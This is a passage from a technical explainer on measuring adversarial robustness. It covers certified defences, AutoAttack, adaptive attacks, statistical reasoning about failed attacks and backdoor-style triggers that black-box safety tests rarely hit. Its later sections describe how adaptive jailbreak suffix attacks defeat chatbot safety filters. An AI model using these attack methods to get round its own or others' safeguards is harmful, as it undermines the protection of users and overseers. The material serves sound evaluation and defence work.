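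Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90% of the 100,000 copies get that label, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With only 1,000 copies, the bound would fall to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 at this noise level, because a small share of other labels could still be missing from the sample.

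The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of error for each picture, whereas a correct interval or integer-programming proof has none. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified for 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so clean accuracy fell from 67% at the noise level used for radius 0.5 to 44% at the level used for 3.0.

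### The limits of a certificate

A certificate covers one input, one set of permitted changes and one model. For instance, a certificate for a limit on pixel changes does not cover a rotated photograph. Each new photograph also needs its own certificate, which took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet picture with smoothing.

The guarantee from smoothing applies to $g$, not to the network $f$ inside it, so a company that certifies $g$ and then installs $f$ alone has no guarantee. The installed version of $g$ is also only an approximation, because it estimates the most common label from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues let this version abstain when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier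 abstain much more often, which may matter if the system has to give an answer.

A proof can also establish the wrong property. Most certificates show that the label stays the same, whether or not that label is correct. In the aircraft example, someone had to decide what distance counts as "far enough" before Katz and colleagues could prove anything about it. Tjeng and colleagues note that defining the set of pictures that look the same to a person remains an open problem.

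The model that the verifier analyses may also differ from the one that runs. The verifier may leave out a step that resizes the picture, or treat numbers as exact when the running classifier rounds them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of certification research, argues that certificates are still far from ready for widespread use as a security measure.

### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2026

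Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are easiest to compare on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 defended classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, for a large adversarially trained network post-processed with MeanSparse. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues was about 35 percentage points lower, at 40.39%, for an earlier 1-Lipschitz design called SortNet.

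| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | None reported |
| Melis and colleagues' teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | None reported | 40.39% |
| Melis and colleagues' student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The 35-point gap is between two different classifiers, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty about either one. SortNet's worst-case robustness lies between its certified accuracy of 40.39% and its clean accuracy of 54.84%. MeanSparse's is at most 75.28%, its accuracy under AutoAttack, and its lower bound is zero because it has no certificates. Nobody has proved that MeanSparse is more robust than SortNet, but it probably is, given how many attacks researchers have tried on networks of this kind.

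Much of the difference seems to come from the networks rather than the proofs. The teacher has the same small seven-layer design as the student, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 1.6 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The other 33 points are the gap between this small adversarially trained network and a much larger one. So if large networks are as robust as they appear, a verifier that could handle them might raise the certified record considerably.

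Certified classifiers also lose more accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches 99.5% accuracy, about six points more than MeanSparse and 45 more than SortNet. SortNet therefore mislabels almost half of unaltered pictures, which would be unacceptable for most uses however strong its guarantee.

The student's two bounds are 0.85 points apart, so AutoAttack missed a failing input for at most 85 of the 10,000 test pictures. The attack was close to the best possible on this network. But certified training may make a network easier to attack thoroughly, because it keeps the network's response to small changes simple. The same attack could miss more on a network like MeanSparse, which has no certificate to check the attack against.

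## How much does a failed attack show?

A network like MeanSparse has no certificate, so the only evidence that it is robust is that attacks on it have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the attacks were to succeed if the network was vulnerable, which statisticians call the *power* of a test. If a high-power attack fails, the defence is probably sound, but the failure of a low-power attack is little evidence of robustness because it would probably have failed against a weak defence too.

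### Putting numbers on a failure

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new defences hold, meaning that they are about as robust as their developers claim, and the other 900 are weak. A defence picked at random then has a 10% chance of holding.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defences are sound and that an attack breaks 60% of the 900 weak ones. The other 360 weak defences survive, as do the 100 sound ones, so a failed attack raises the chance that a defence is sound from 10% to about 22% (100 of 460). An attack that breaks 95% of weak defences leaves only 45 of them, which raises the chance to about 69% (100 of 145).

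If $\pi$ is the chance before the attack and $w$ is the attack's power, then

$$P(\text{holds}\mid\text{attack fails})=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-w)}.$$

| Power of the failed attack | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12% | 56% |
| 60% | 22% | 71% |
| 95% | 69% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

To go from 10% to 95% in one test, the attack would have to break 99.4% of weak defences.

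The 10% is only an illustration, but a low starting figure is reasonable for a defence based on a new idea. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers have proposed hundreds of defences and that only a handful lived up to their claims. The paper compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. Finding a mistake in a proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, but it removes the reason to believe it. In the same way, showing that an attack had low power undermines a claim of robustness without breaking the defence. A new variant of adversarial training deserves a higher starting figure, because adversarial training has survived years of attacks.

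A second failed attack adds evidence only if it could have succeeded where the first one failed. If another attack breaks 60% of the 360 weak survivors, 144 remain and the chance of holding rises from 22% to 41%. A near-copy of the first attack would break almost none of them, so the chance would stay near 22%.

Power also matters for individual inputs. If an attack leaves a robust accuracy of $M$ and finds a failing input for a share $w$ of the vulnerable test inputs, worst-case robustness is

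$$1-\frac{1-M}{w}.$$

If $M$ is 60% and $w$ is 80%, the attack breaks 40 of 100 inputs, which is 80% of the vulnerable ones. So 50 inputs are vulnerable, and worst-case robustness is 50%. If $w$ were only 50%, 80 inputs would be vulnerable and worst-case robustness would be 20%. Researchers rarely know $w$, but they can check for the common reasons it might be low.

### Attacks that do not fit the defence

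Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defences came with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were robust, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences and attacked each one. For variety, they took only one defence where several used the same idea, and they reported all thirteen results.

All thirteen defences were much less robust than claimed, and most were no more robust than an ordinary baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

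Almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Many had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and run it on their own defence without working out what needed to change. The successful attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The table lists what Tramèr and colleagues did differently and how many of the thirteen defences each change was relevant to. Most defences appear in more than one row.

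| Change to the attack or the training | Defences |
| --- | --- |
| Attack the whole defence, including any step that alters the picture first | 7 |
| Concentrate on the one or two components that the defence depends on | 6 |
| Give the attack a different objective, such as one particular wrong label | 6 |
| Use a loss that is higher only when the attack is closer to success | 5 |
| Try other search methods, including ones without gradients | 5 |
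| Use a stronger attack in adversarial training | 3 |

One alternative objective works against many systems that detect adversarial examples. The attacker picks an ordinary picture with a different label and alters the original until both pictures have nearly the same representation at some inner layer of the network. A detector that relies on such representations then has little information for telling the altered picture from an ordinary one.

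No change in the table applied to more than seven defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". When a paper reports that an adaptive attack failed, readers therefore need to know how its developers fitted it to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues claim only that the tests gave no good reason to believe in the ideas behind the thirteen defences, not that those ideas are worthless.

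### A loss that rewards the wrong input

An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Most gradient attacks try to maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. Suppose that a classifier has three labels and the attacker can reach two altered pictures. For the first, the right label gets 40% and the two wrong labels get 30% each, so the loss is 0.92. For the second, the right label gets 45%, one wrong label gets 50% and the other gets 5%, so the loss is 0.80. The classifier labels the first picture correctly and the second incorrectly. Even an attack that always finds the highest loss would pick the first picture and report a failure.

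In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and compared how much the loss rose in successful and failed attempts. In some failed attempts, it rose as much as in successful ones, or more. In the ten failed attempts with the largest rises, the probability had spread over several wrong labels, and none had overtaken the rest. The gradients were usable, so gradient masking did not cause these failures.

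Xia and colleagues attribute the total error of an evaluation to three causes. The permitted set may leave out pictures that look the same to a person, the loss may not match what counts as a failure, and the search may miss the highest loss. A better loss may eliminate the mismatch, but no practical search is certain to find the highest loss.

### Poor settings and small budgets

A developer running an attack such as PGD must choose its settings, including the step size, the number of updates and the loss. Bad choices weaken the attack and make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices by using the same settings for every model, dataset and type of limit on pixel changes.

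| Component | What it does | Budget per picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient attack that adjusts its own step size | 100 updates |
| Targeted APGD | The same search with a different loss, aimed at one wrong label at a time | 100 updates for each of 9 labels |
| Targeted FAB | Gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 100 updates for each of 9 labels |
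| Square | Random search that uses only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step of twice the pixel budget, which is large enough to cross the whole permitted set. It reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints, which come after 22, 41 and 57 updates and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far. It does the same if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later.

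Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD usually levels off after a few updates, at a lower value than APGD reaches. This weakens the common check of doubling the number of updates to see whether the attack succeeds more often. With the wrong step size, the result may stay the same even though the attack has missed some adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues advise trying several step sizes as well.

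Targeted APGD uses a variant of a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The basic version is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the right label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. It is positive only if a wrong label has the top score. In the three-label example, it is −1 for the picture that fails to fool the classifier and about 0.05 for the one that succeeds, so an attack that maximises it would choose correctly.

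Dividing by a difference of scores also avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when probabilities are very close to 0 and 1. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 pushes its probabilities to those extremes but leaves the DLR loss unchanged. APGD with cross-entropy reduced one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 41.16%.

Across 43 defended models, the choice of loss affected the strength of PGD attacks more than the step size did. The best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Automatic step sizes lowered this only to 54.00%, but also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%.

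The published evaluations that Croce and Hein rechecked often used attacks too weak to reveal how vulnerable the models were. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of eight models to more than 30 percentage points below the reported figure. Each of AutoAttack's component attacks also failed badly on some models. APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best component did, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59. For targeted APGD, the gap was never more than 12 points.

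For one MNIST classifier, a certificate lets us estimate the power of both the developers' original attack and AutoAttack. The classifier's clean accuracy was 98.38%, and its developers reported 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%. An attacker could therefore break correctly labelled pictures making up between 4.42% and 5.06% of the test set. AutoAttack broke 4.42%, so its power was at least 87%. The original attack broke 2.00%, so its power was at most 45%, assuming that the developers used the whole test set. This is probably a favourable case for AutoAttack, because the developers had trained the network to be easy to certify.

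### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its fixed settings prevent careless choices, but it can't adapt to an unusual defence. For classifiers with random components, they had to average gradients over 20 draws, leave out FAB and change how Square accepts an update.

Later attacks found failing inputs that earlier methods had missed. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested nearly 50 defended models and report lower robust accuracy than existing methods found in every case, with about a tenth as many updates on average. Their attack first tries random starting directions and records which ones succeed. In a study of eleven models, the successful directions had a bias that differed from model to model, so the attack uses that bias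 to choose later starting points.

Before each new attempt, the attack also ranks the remaining pictures by loss and drops those with the lowest, which leaves more computation for pictures that are closer to being misclassified. This is a good way to lower the upper bound on robustness when computation is limited. But the attack searches less on the pictures it drops early, so their survival is weaker evidence that they are safe.

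*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* also automates the choice of attacks. Croce and Hein picked their four by hand, whereas this method searches for a good combination, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. Such tools make routine tests more powerful, but they can only combine methods that someone has already programmed, so a person may still have to find the reason a defence fails if that reason is new.

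### Planting failures to test the attack

An attack with a programming error may produce results that look like those of a correct attack on a robust model. Checking for signs of masked gradients catches some errors, but running the attack on a model known to be vulnerable is a more direct check. Carlini and colleagues suggested building deliberately broken models for this purpose. Zimmermann and colleagues developed the idea into a test that uses a vulnerable model close to the original defence.

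For each test picture, they proceed as follows:

1. They draw random pictures from the permitted set, some well inside it and some on its boundary.
2. They run these pictures through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. They train a new last layer to give the inner pictures one label and the boundary pictures another. The original picture belongs with the inner ones.
4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, every boundary picture is a known adversarial example. If it doesn't, they skip this test picture.
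5. They run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any failing input.

The test score is the share of pictures for which the attack succeeds. A strong enough attack should score close to 1, because every picture has at least one failing input. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. One of these was for a defence that nobody had broken before. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, but their attack scored only 0.04 on the test. The score was low because a bug in the code let part of the network keep updating its internal statistics, so the model changed while the attack was running. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0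 on the test and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

If a defence detects and rejects adversarial examples, an attack on it must pass two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted pictures. A weak attack might pass this version while ignoring the detector, so in the second the attack must find a planted picture that the detector rejects. For one detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%, the original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it targeted only the classifier. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and brought accuracy below 12%.

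Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the classifier's label rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the modified network labels every original picture correctly. In the other, the test was too easy because random guessing found a planted failure more than 75% of the time.

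The test gets harder as the failing part of the permitted set gets smaller. Zimmermann and colleagues varied this for a defence whose accuracy was 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% under three different attacks. As they made the failing region smaller, random guessing and the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest attack still succeeded every time. They advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse. Because the score changes with the difficulty, it is not a direct estimate of the attack's power on the original model, or a valid input to the formula for worst-case robustness given earlier.

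An attack can fail the test and still break the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a stronger attack on each of the thirteen defences. All of these attacks greatly reduced accuracy, but four failed the test. Two of those four were components of AutoAttack, which is not designed for any particular defence, so an attack tailored to those defences might reduce accuracy further.

### Defences tuned against their own test

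Even an attack with high power loses much of it when developers use it to design the defence. Suppose that an attack breaks 95% of weak defences. A developer with a weak idea runs it, sees the defence fail, changes something and tries again. If each version has an independent 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of 20 versions survives is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

The attack now exposes only 36% of weak ideas, down from 95%. If the developer publishes the surviving version, the chance that it holds rises from 10% to about 15%. It would have risen to 69% if the same attack had failed against the first and only version. Readers usually cannot tell the two situations apart, because developers rarely report how many versions failed.

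Real versions of a defence are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but the same thing can happen without the developer intending it. Choosing the version that does best under an attack favours both robust versions and versions that merely obstruct that attack. Adversarial training automates the same kind of selection by adjusting the network's parameters thousands of times to resist one attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest available beforehand. The network may have learned to mask the gradients that the attack uses.

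Surviving a standard test such as AutoAttack is weaker evidence of robustness for defences whose developers used it to choose between designs than for defences that predate it.

The remedy is to test the defense with an attack that played no part in its design. If a new attack with 95% power also fails against the version chosen from 20, the chance that the defense holds rises from 15% to about 78%. This assumes that the changes that defeated the first attack don't also help against the new one, so the new attack should work differently.

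A failed attack also shows more if someone other than the defence's developers designed it. Developers want their defence to survive, so Carlini and colleagues advise them to change their frame of mind once it is finished and try as hard as they can to break it. An independent attacker already wants to break it, because a broken defence is a publishable result. Outsiders broke the thirteen defences in 2020 and later broke twelve defences for language models.

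Independent testing is much easier when developers publish their code and trained model. For their 2018 study of nine defences, Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild some of them, which took five times as long as the attacks, according to Carlini and colleagues. Rebuilding also introduces doubt, because a successful attack on a copy may be due to a mistake in the copy.

The best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 47.04% when its developers measured it. Many researchers then used it as a standard target, and AutoAttack later lowered the figure to 44.04%. A drop of only three points after so much effort is much stronger evidence of robustness than the original measurement was. An obscure defence may have no published attack against it only because nobody has tried to break it.

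### Random tests and rare failures

Random testing is far less likely than a directed attack to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. If the chance that the system never fails was initially put at 10%, passing all million trials would raise it to only 10.01%.

Random tests do allow a firm statement about how often failures occur. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

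$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure would be less than 5%, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper limit on the rate. After a thousand trials without a failure the limit is 0.3%, and after a million it is three in a million. A chatbot that passed a million random prompts could still fail 3,000 times in the next billion. To bring the limit down to one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion trials without a failure.

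For small samples the exact equation is better than the approximation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and none held up, which gives a 95% upper limit of 21% on the share of defences that would. The starting figure of 10% is compatible with this, though the thirteen were not a random sample.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker does not draw at random. If 10,000 random permitted changes to a picture all fail to fool the classifier, the 95% upper limit on the share of permitted changes that would fool it is 0.03%. A CIFAR-10 picture has roughly 10^3,780 permitted versions at 8/255, so as many as 3 × 10^3,776 of them could still fool the classifier.

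Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker cannot cause a failure, chance events are unlikely to cause one either. A strong attack that fails can therefore be more informative about very rare accidents than millions of random trials, provided the accidents lie within the permitted set.

### Triggers that tests rarely hit

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models that behave safely except on certain trigger inputs, which may be much rarer in testing than in use. For example, developers might test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows.

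If each random test input has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, a tester needs $1/\varepsilon$ queries on average to hit one. To hit at least one with probability $1-\eta$, it is enough to make

$$m=\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. For a trigger with a frequency of one in a thousand, the average is 1,000 queries, and 2,996 are enough for a 95% chance. This is the $3/n$ rule in reverse.

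Srivastava also derives a limit on how accurately a tester can estimate the risk in use. Let $\delta$ be the frequency of triggers in use and $L$ the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and others. After $m$ random queries, every method of estimation has an average error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

on either the safe model or the one with the trigger. Suppose that triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in use, and that the model always fails on them and never otherwise. After 1,000 queries, the error is at least 11 percentage points for one of the two models. The tester has probably seen no trigger, and without one the two models give the same answers.

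Srivastava constructs a family of models for which choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. A function scatters the triggers over all possible inputs so evenly that a tester can't use earlier answers to locate them. The chance of hitting a trigger in $m$ queries is then at most $m\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the trigger frequency. With a trigger frequency of one in a million and 1,000 queries, the chance is at most 0.1%.

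In this family, however, triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing, so the hidden risk is small. Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to construct a large hidden risk that an adaptive tester cannot find. Someone with a secret key can produce a trigger at will, but no efficient tester who sees only the model's outputs can find one. The argument resembles the one for planted backdoors, and it fails if the tester can run the function that defines the trigger.

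These results come from a preprint and concern models constructed to be as hard to test as possible. Srivastava does not claim that ordinary training produces such models. The proofs assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically until a trigger appears, so a tester cannot tell when an input is close to the trigger. An ordinary image classifier's scores usually shift slightly as an input gets closer to being misclassified, and score-based attacks follow those shifts.

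## How tight are the bounds for language models?

How tight the bounds are depends mostly on the defence. If an attack breaks a chatbot's defence on every request, the upper bound on robustness is zero and therefore exact. Defences that add randomness have withstood the same attack on up to 88% of requests, but their true robustness could be almost anything below that.

### What changes with text

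Someone attacking an image classifier can raise a pixel's brightness by one level and see how the loss changes. Text has no equally small step. Swapping one token for another may leave a sentence's meaning alone or reverse it. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, but most points near an embedding don't correspond to any token. The attacker has to jump to a real token, and by then the gradient may be a poor guide. (Some attacks alter the embeddings directly, which nobody can do by typing a prompt.)

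Researchers also have no standard permitted set for text. Chen and colleagues let their attacker add 20 tokens to the end of a request, but their certificates cover replacing up to a given number of existing tokens. Nasr and colleagues let attackers write whole passages for a model to read. A result for one of these sets is weak evidence about the others.

Even a tight limit on added text allows changes that make a request no longer harmful. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dangerous request followed by "Do not answer this", which adds only four tokens. A safety filter may be right to allow the new request. For images, a small enough limit on pixel changes prevents this problem.

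Finally, the result depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues' judge counts the attack as successful if the reply contains none of ten refusal phrases.

### The same defences against two attackers

Chen and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of about 500, and tested three chatbot models with several defences. Four of the defences are deterministic:

- A perplexity filter rejects prompts with very improbable wording, which many attack suffixes have.
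- ICD adds examples of refusals to the prompt.
- Self-reminder adds an instruction to behave safely.
- PAT adds a safety text found by optimisation.

Two others randomly mask a quarter of the tokens or replace them with random ones. A language model then tries to restore the text before the chatbot reads it.

In the first test, the attacker optimised each suffix against the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. In the second, the attacker optimised it against the whole system, including the defence. The table shows the share of requests the chatbot refused in the first test, then in the second.

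| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity filter | 98%, then 0% | 70%, then 0% | 100%, then 0% |
| ICD | 96%, then 0% | 94%, then 0% | 100%, then 0% |
| Self-reminder | 86%, then 0% | 100%, then 0% | 98%, then 0% |
| PAT | 86%, then 0% | 98%, then 2% | 100%, then 0% |
| Random replacement | 92%, then 82% | 100%, then 86% | 100%, then 82% |
| Random masking | 86%, then 86% | 100%, then 88% | 100%, then 80% |

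Without any defence, all three models refused 0% of requests under this attack. The deterministic defences therefore appear to work very well against an attacker who ignores them, but give almost no protection against one who takes them into account. Athalye and Carlini criticised tests of image defences that used an "oblivious" attacker, who resembles the one who ignores the defences here.

The result of the first test also depended heavily on the choice of attack. Chen and colleagues transferred suffixes and prompts from five other attacks to the defended models. On Vicuna-7B with the perplexity filter, their own attack was the weakest of the six and left robustness at 98%, while an attack called MAC lowered it to 24%. A suffix fitted closely to one system may work badly on a slightly different one.

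### How a mismatch inflates robustness

Chen and colleagues removed one part of the attack at a time to find out what made the second test so effective. They used Llama-3-8B behind the perplexity filter and allowed 100 steps per request. The complete attack succeeded on 88% of requests.

The complete attack treats the filter and the model as one function from prompt to reply, and searches for a suffix that makes the wanted reply more probable, with no separate objective for the filter. When the attack fitted its suffixes to the model alone, its success rate fell to 8%. Measured robustness rose from 12% to 92%, although the system under test had not changed. As described earlier, the success rate fell by about as much when the tokens used in the search differed from those the model received.

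More surprisingly, using gradients made the attack less successful. The attack is based on GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then measures the loss for a sample of them. Chen and colleagues dropped the shortlist and drew replacements from the whole vocabulary. When they restored it, success fell from 88% to 42.7%, and each step needed more computation. They explain that many defences contain steps without useful derivatives, which makes the gradients unreliable.

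The three runs with gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But all three rates are below 86%, the lowest rate among the runs without gradients. The comparison covers one model and one defence.

Since the complete attack only compares losses, it doesn't need the model's parameters. A black-box attacker could run it if the defended system returned the probability it assigns to a chosen reply, and if the attacker knew how the system splits text into tokens. The full 500 steps would take up to 256,000 queries per request. So these "white-box" results also apply to a score-based attacker with that access, but not to someone who sees only the chatbot's replies.

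### Why 62% to 88% is a loose bound

SmoothLLM, a third randomised defence, changes characters instead of tokens. Under the attack on the whole system, its measured robustness was 62% to 68%, compared with 80% to 88% for masking and replacement. These figures are upper bounds, and there is good reason to think the true values are lower.

The attack picks the best of 512 candidates at each step by comparing their losses. With a random defence, the same suffix gets a different loss each time, so the attack may keep a suffix whose loss was low only by chance. Chen and colleagues designed the attack for deterministic defences and report that it did not converge reliably on random ones within 1,000 steps. Averaging each loss over many draws, the usual remedy for image classifiers, would multiply the computation needed to compare all 512 candidates.

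Their other argument, that 20 tokens can make a harmful request look harmless to a safety filter, is weaker than it seems. Their example suffix is an instruction to refuse the request and explain the danger. It might well get the request past the filter, but a chatbot that follows it does nothing harmful.

Another hint comes from ICA, a handwritten attack that puts examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests into the prompt. Vicuna-7B withstood ICA on 66% of requests with no defence, but on only 16% with random replacement and 30% with random masking. The defences may have garbled some requests so badly that the chatbot didn't refuse them, and the judge would have counted even an irrelevant answer as a successful attack. These results don't lower the upper bound on robustness, because ICA prompts are much longer than the permitted 20-token suffix.

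None of this shows how low the true figure is. A lower bound has to come from a certificate.

### A certificate for masked text

Randomised smoothing certifies image classifiers by adding Gaussian noise. For text, it can mask words instead. Chen and colleagues apply this method to a safety detector, a language model that they prompt to label each request safe or unsafe.

The smoothed detector makes many copies of the request and masks each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, independently of the others. A language model fills in the gaps, and the underlying detector labels each completed copy. The request's score $p_A$ is the share of copies labeled unsafe. The proof treats the gap-filling as part of the underlying detector, so it holds however well the language model fills the gaps.

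Suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ positions. The original and altered requests then produce the same copies with the same probabilities, because they differ only where the masks are. Otherwise, with probability $1-\beta^d$, at least one of the $d$ original tokens is visible, and the altered request could never produce that copy.

The worst case for the defender is a detector that relies as much as possible on copies of the second kind. They can account for at most $1-\beta^d$ of its score, so at least $p_A-(1-\beta^d)$ must come from copies that both requests produce. The detector labels those unsafe whichever request they came from. The altered request's score $p_{\text{adv}}$ is therefore at least

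$$p_{\text{adv}}\;\ge\;p_A-1+\beta^d.$$

If a request has a score of 0.99 and the masking probability is 0.25, then after three replacements $\beta^d$ is about 0.0156 and the score is at least 0.0056. After four, $\beta^d$ is about 0.0039 and the formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing.

Nobody can derive a better guarantee from $p_A$ alone, because some detector with that $p_A$ has exactly this worst score. A stronger guarantee would need more information about the detector.

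Random replacement requires a longer calculation because either request can produce any possible copy, but with different probabilities. The worst detector labels as unsafe the copies with the highest ratio of probability under the original request to probability under the altered one. Chen and colleagues sort the copies by this ratio and add up their probabilities until they reach $p_A$. For the same score, this certificate is at least as good as the one for masking, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the two are nearly identical.

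### The detection threshold

A smoothed image classifier with two labels needs more than half the votes. That threshold is unworkable for language models because replacing a single token can lower the guaranteed score to 0.25 or less. Chen and colleagues instead treat a request as unsafe if its score is at least 0.000046, or 46 copies in a million.

They chose this threshold by making 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. When the detector labels none of the copies unsafe, the prompt's true score is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They had no separate prompts to check the threshold on, so they don't claim that the detector would let every harmless request through.

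The certificates depend on this very low threshold. In a test on three of the detectors, masking could certify against an average of 1.64 replaced tokens. Raising the threshold to 0.01 reduced the average to 0.89, and at 0.1 it was zero.

A low threshold also requires a lot of computation. If an altered request's score is exactly 0.000046, the system needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance that at least one is labelled unsafe. Chen and colleagues used a million copies per request to estimate the scores, and computing all the certificates took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

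### How many tokens the certificates cover

The table gives the average certified radius, the number of replacements anywhere in a request that provably cannot get the request past the detector. The masking or replacement probability was 0.1.

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit from meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking (tokens) | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
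| Random replacement (tokens) | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

For the last column, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens in each request that carry its harmful meaning. Removing them all makes the request harmless, so a detector that judges correctly can be robust to changes in at most one token fewer than that number. This limit averages 2.12 tokens, and the GPT-4o detector comes close to it, so the certificates are fairly tight for short requests. The radius is small mainly because changing about three tokens often makes a harmful request harmless.

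The gap between the bounds is wider for longer texts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, but the best average certificate for masking was only 6.84. Even with a perfect score, the formula guarantees only $\beta^d$ after $d$ replacements, and this value must stay above the threshold. That allows at most seven replacements at a masking probability of 0.25 and at most four at 0.1. Masking more tokens raises this maximum but hides more of the request. For single requests, the Llama-3-8B detector's average radius fell from 1.82 to 0.94 as the masking probability rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

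One certificate, which used GPT-4o to fill in the masked words, exceeded the limit with an average radius of 2.76. GPT-4o probably filled in some harmful words from the context even after an attacker would have removed them, so the detector kept labelling harmless text unsafe. As with images, the certificate proves that the decision stays the same but doesn't prove that it is correct.

Chen and colleagues also certified robustness in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. They added 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request and masked or replaced tokens only after the first 10. With the Llama-3-8B detector and a probability of 0.25, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking, 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM. These radii count replacements within that region, so they don't mean that the detector is safe against an arbitrary six-token suffix.

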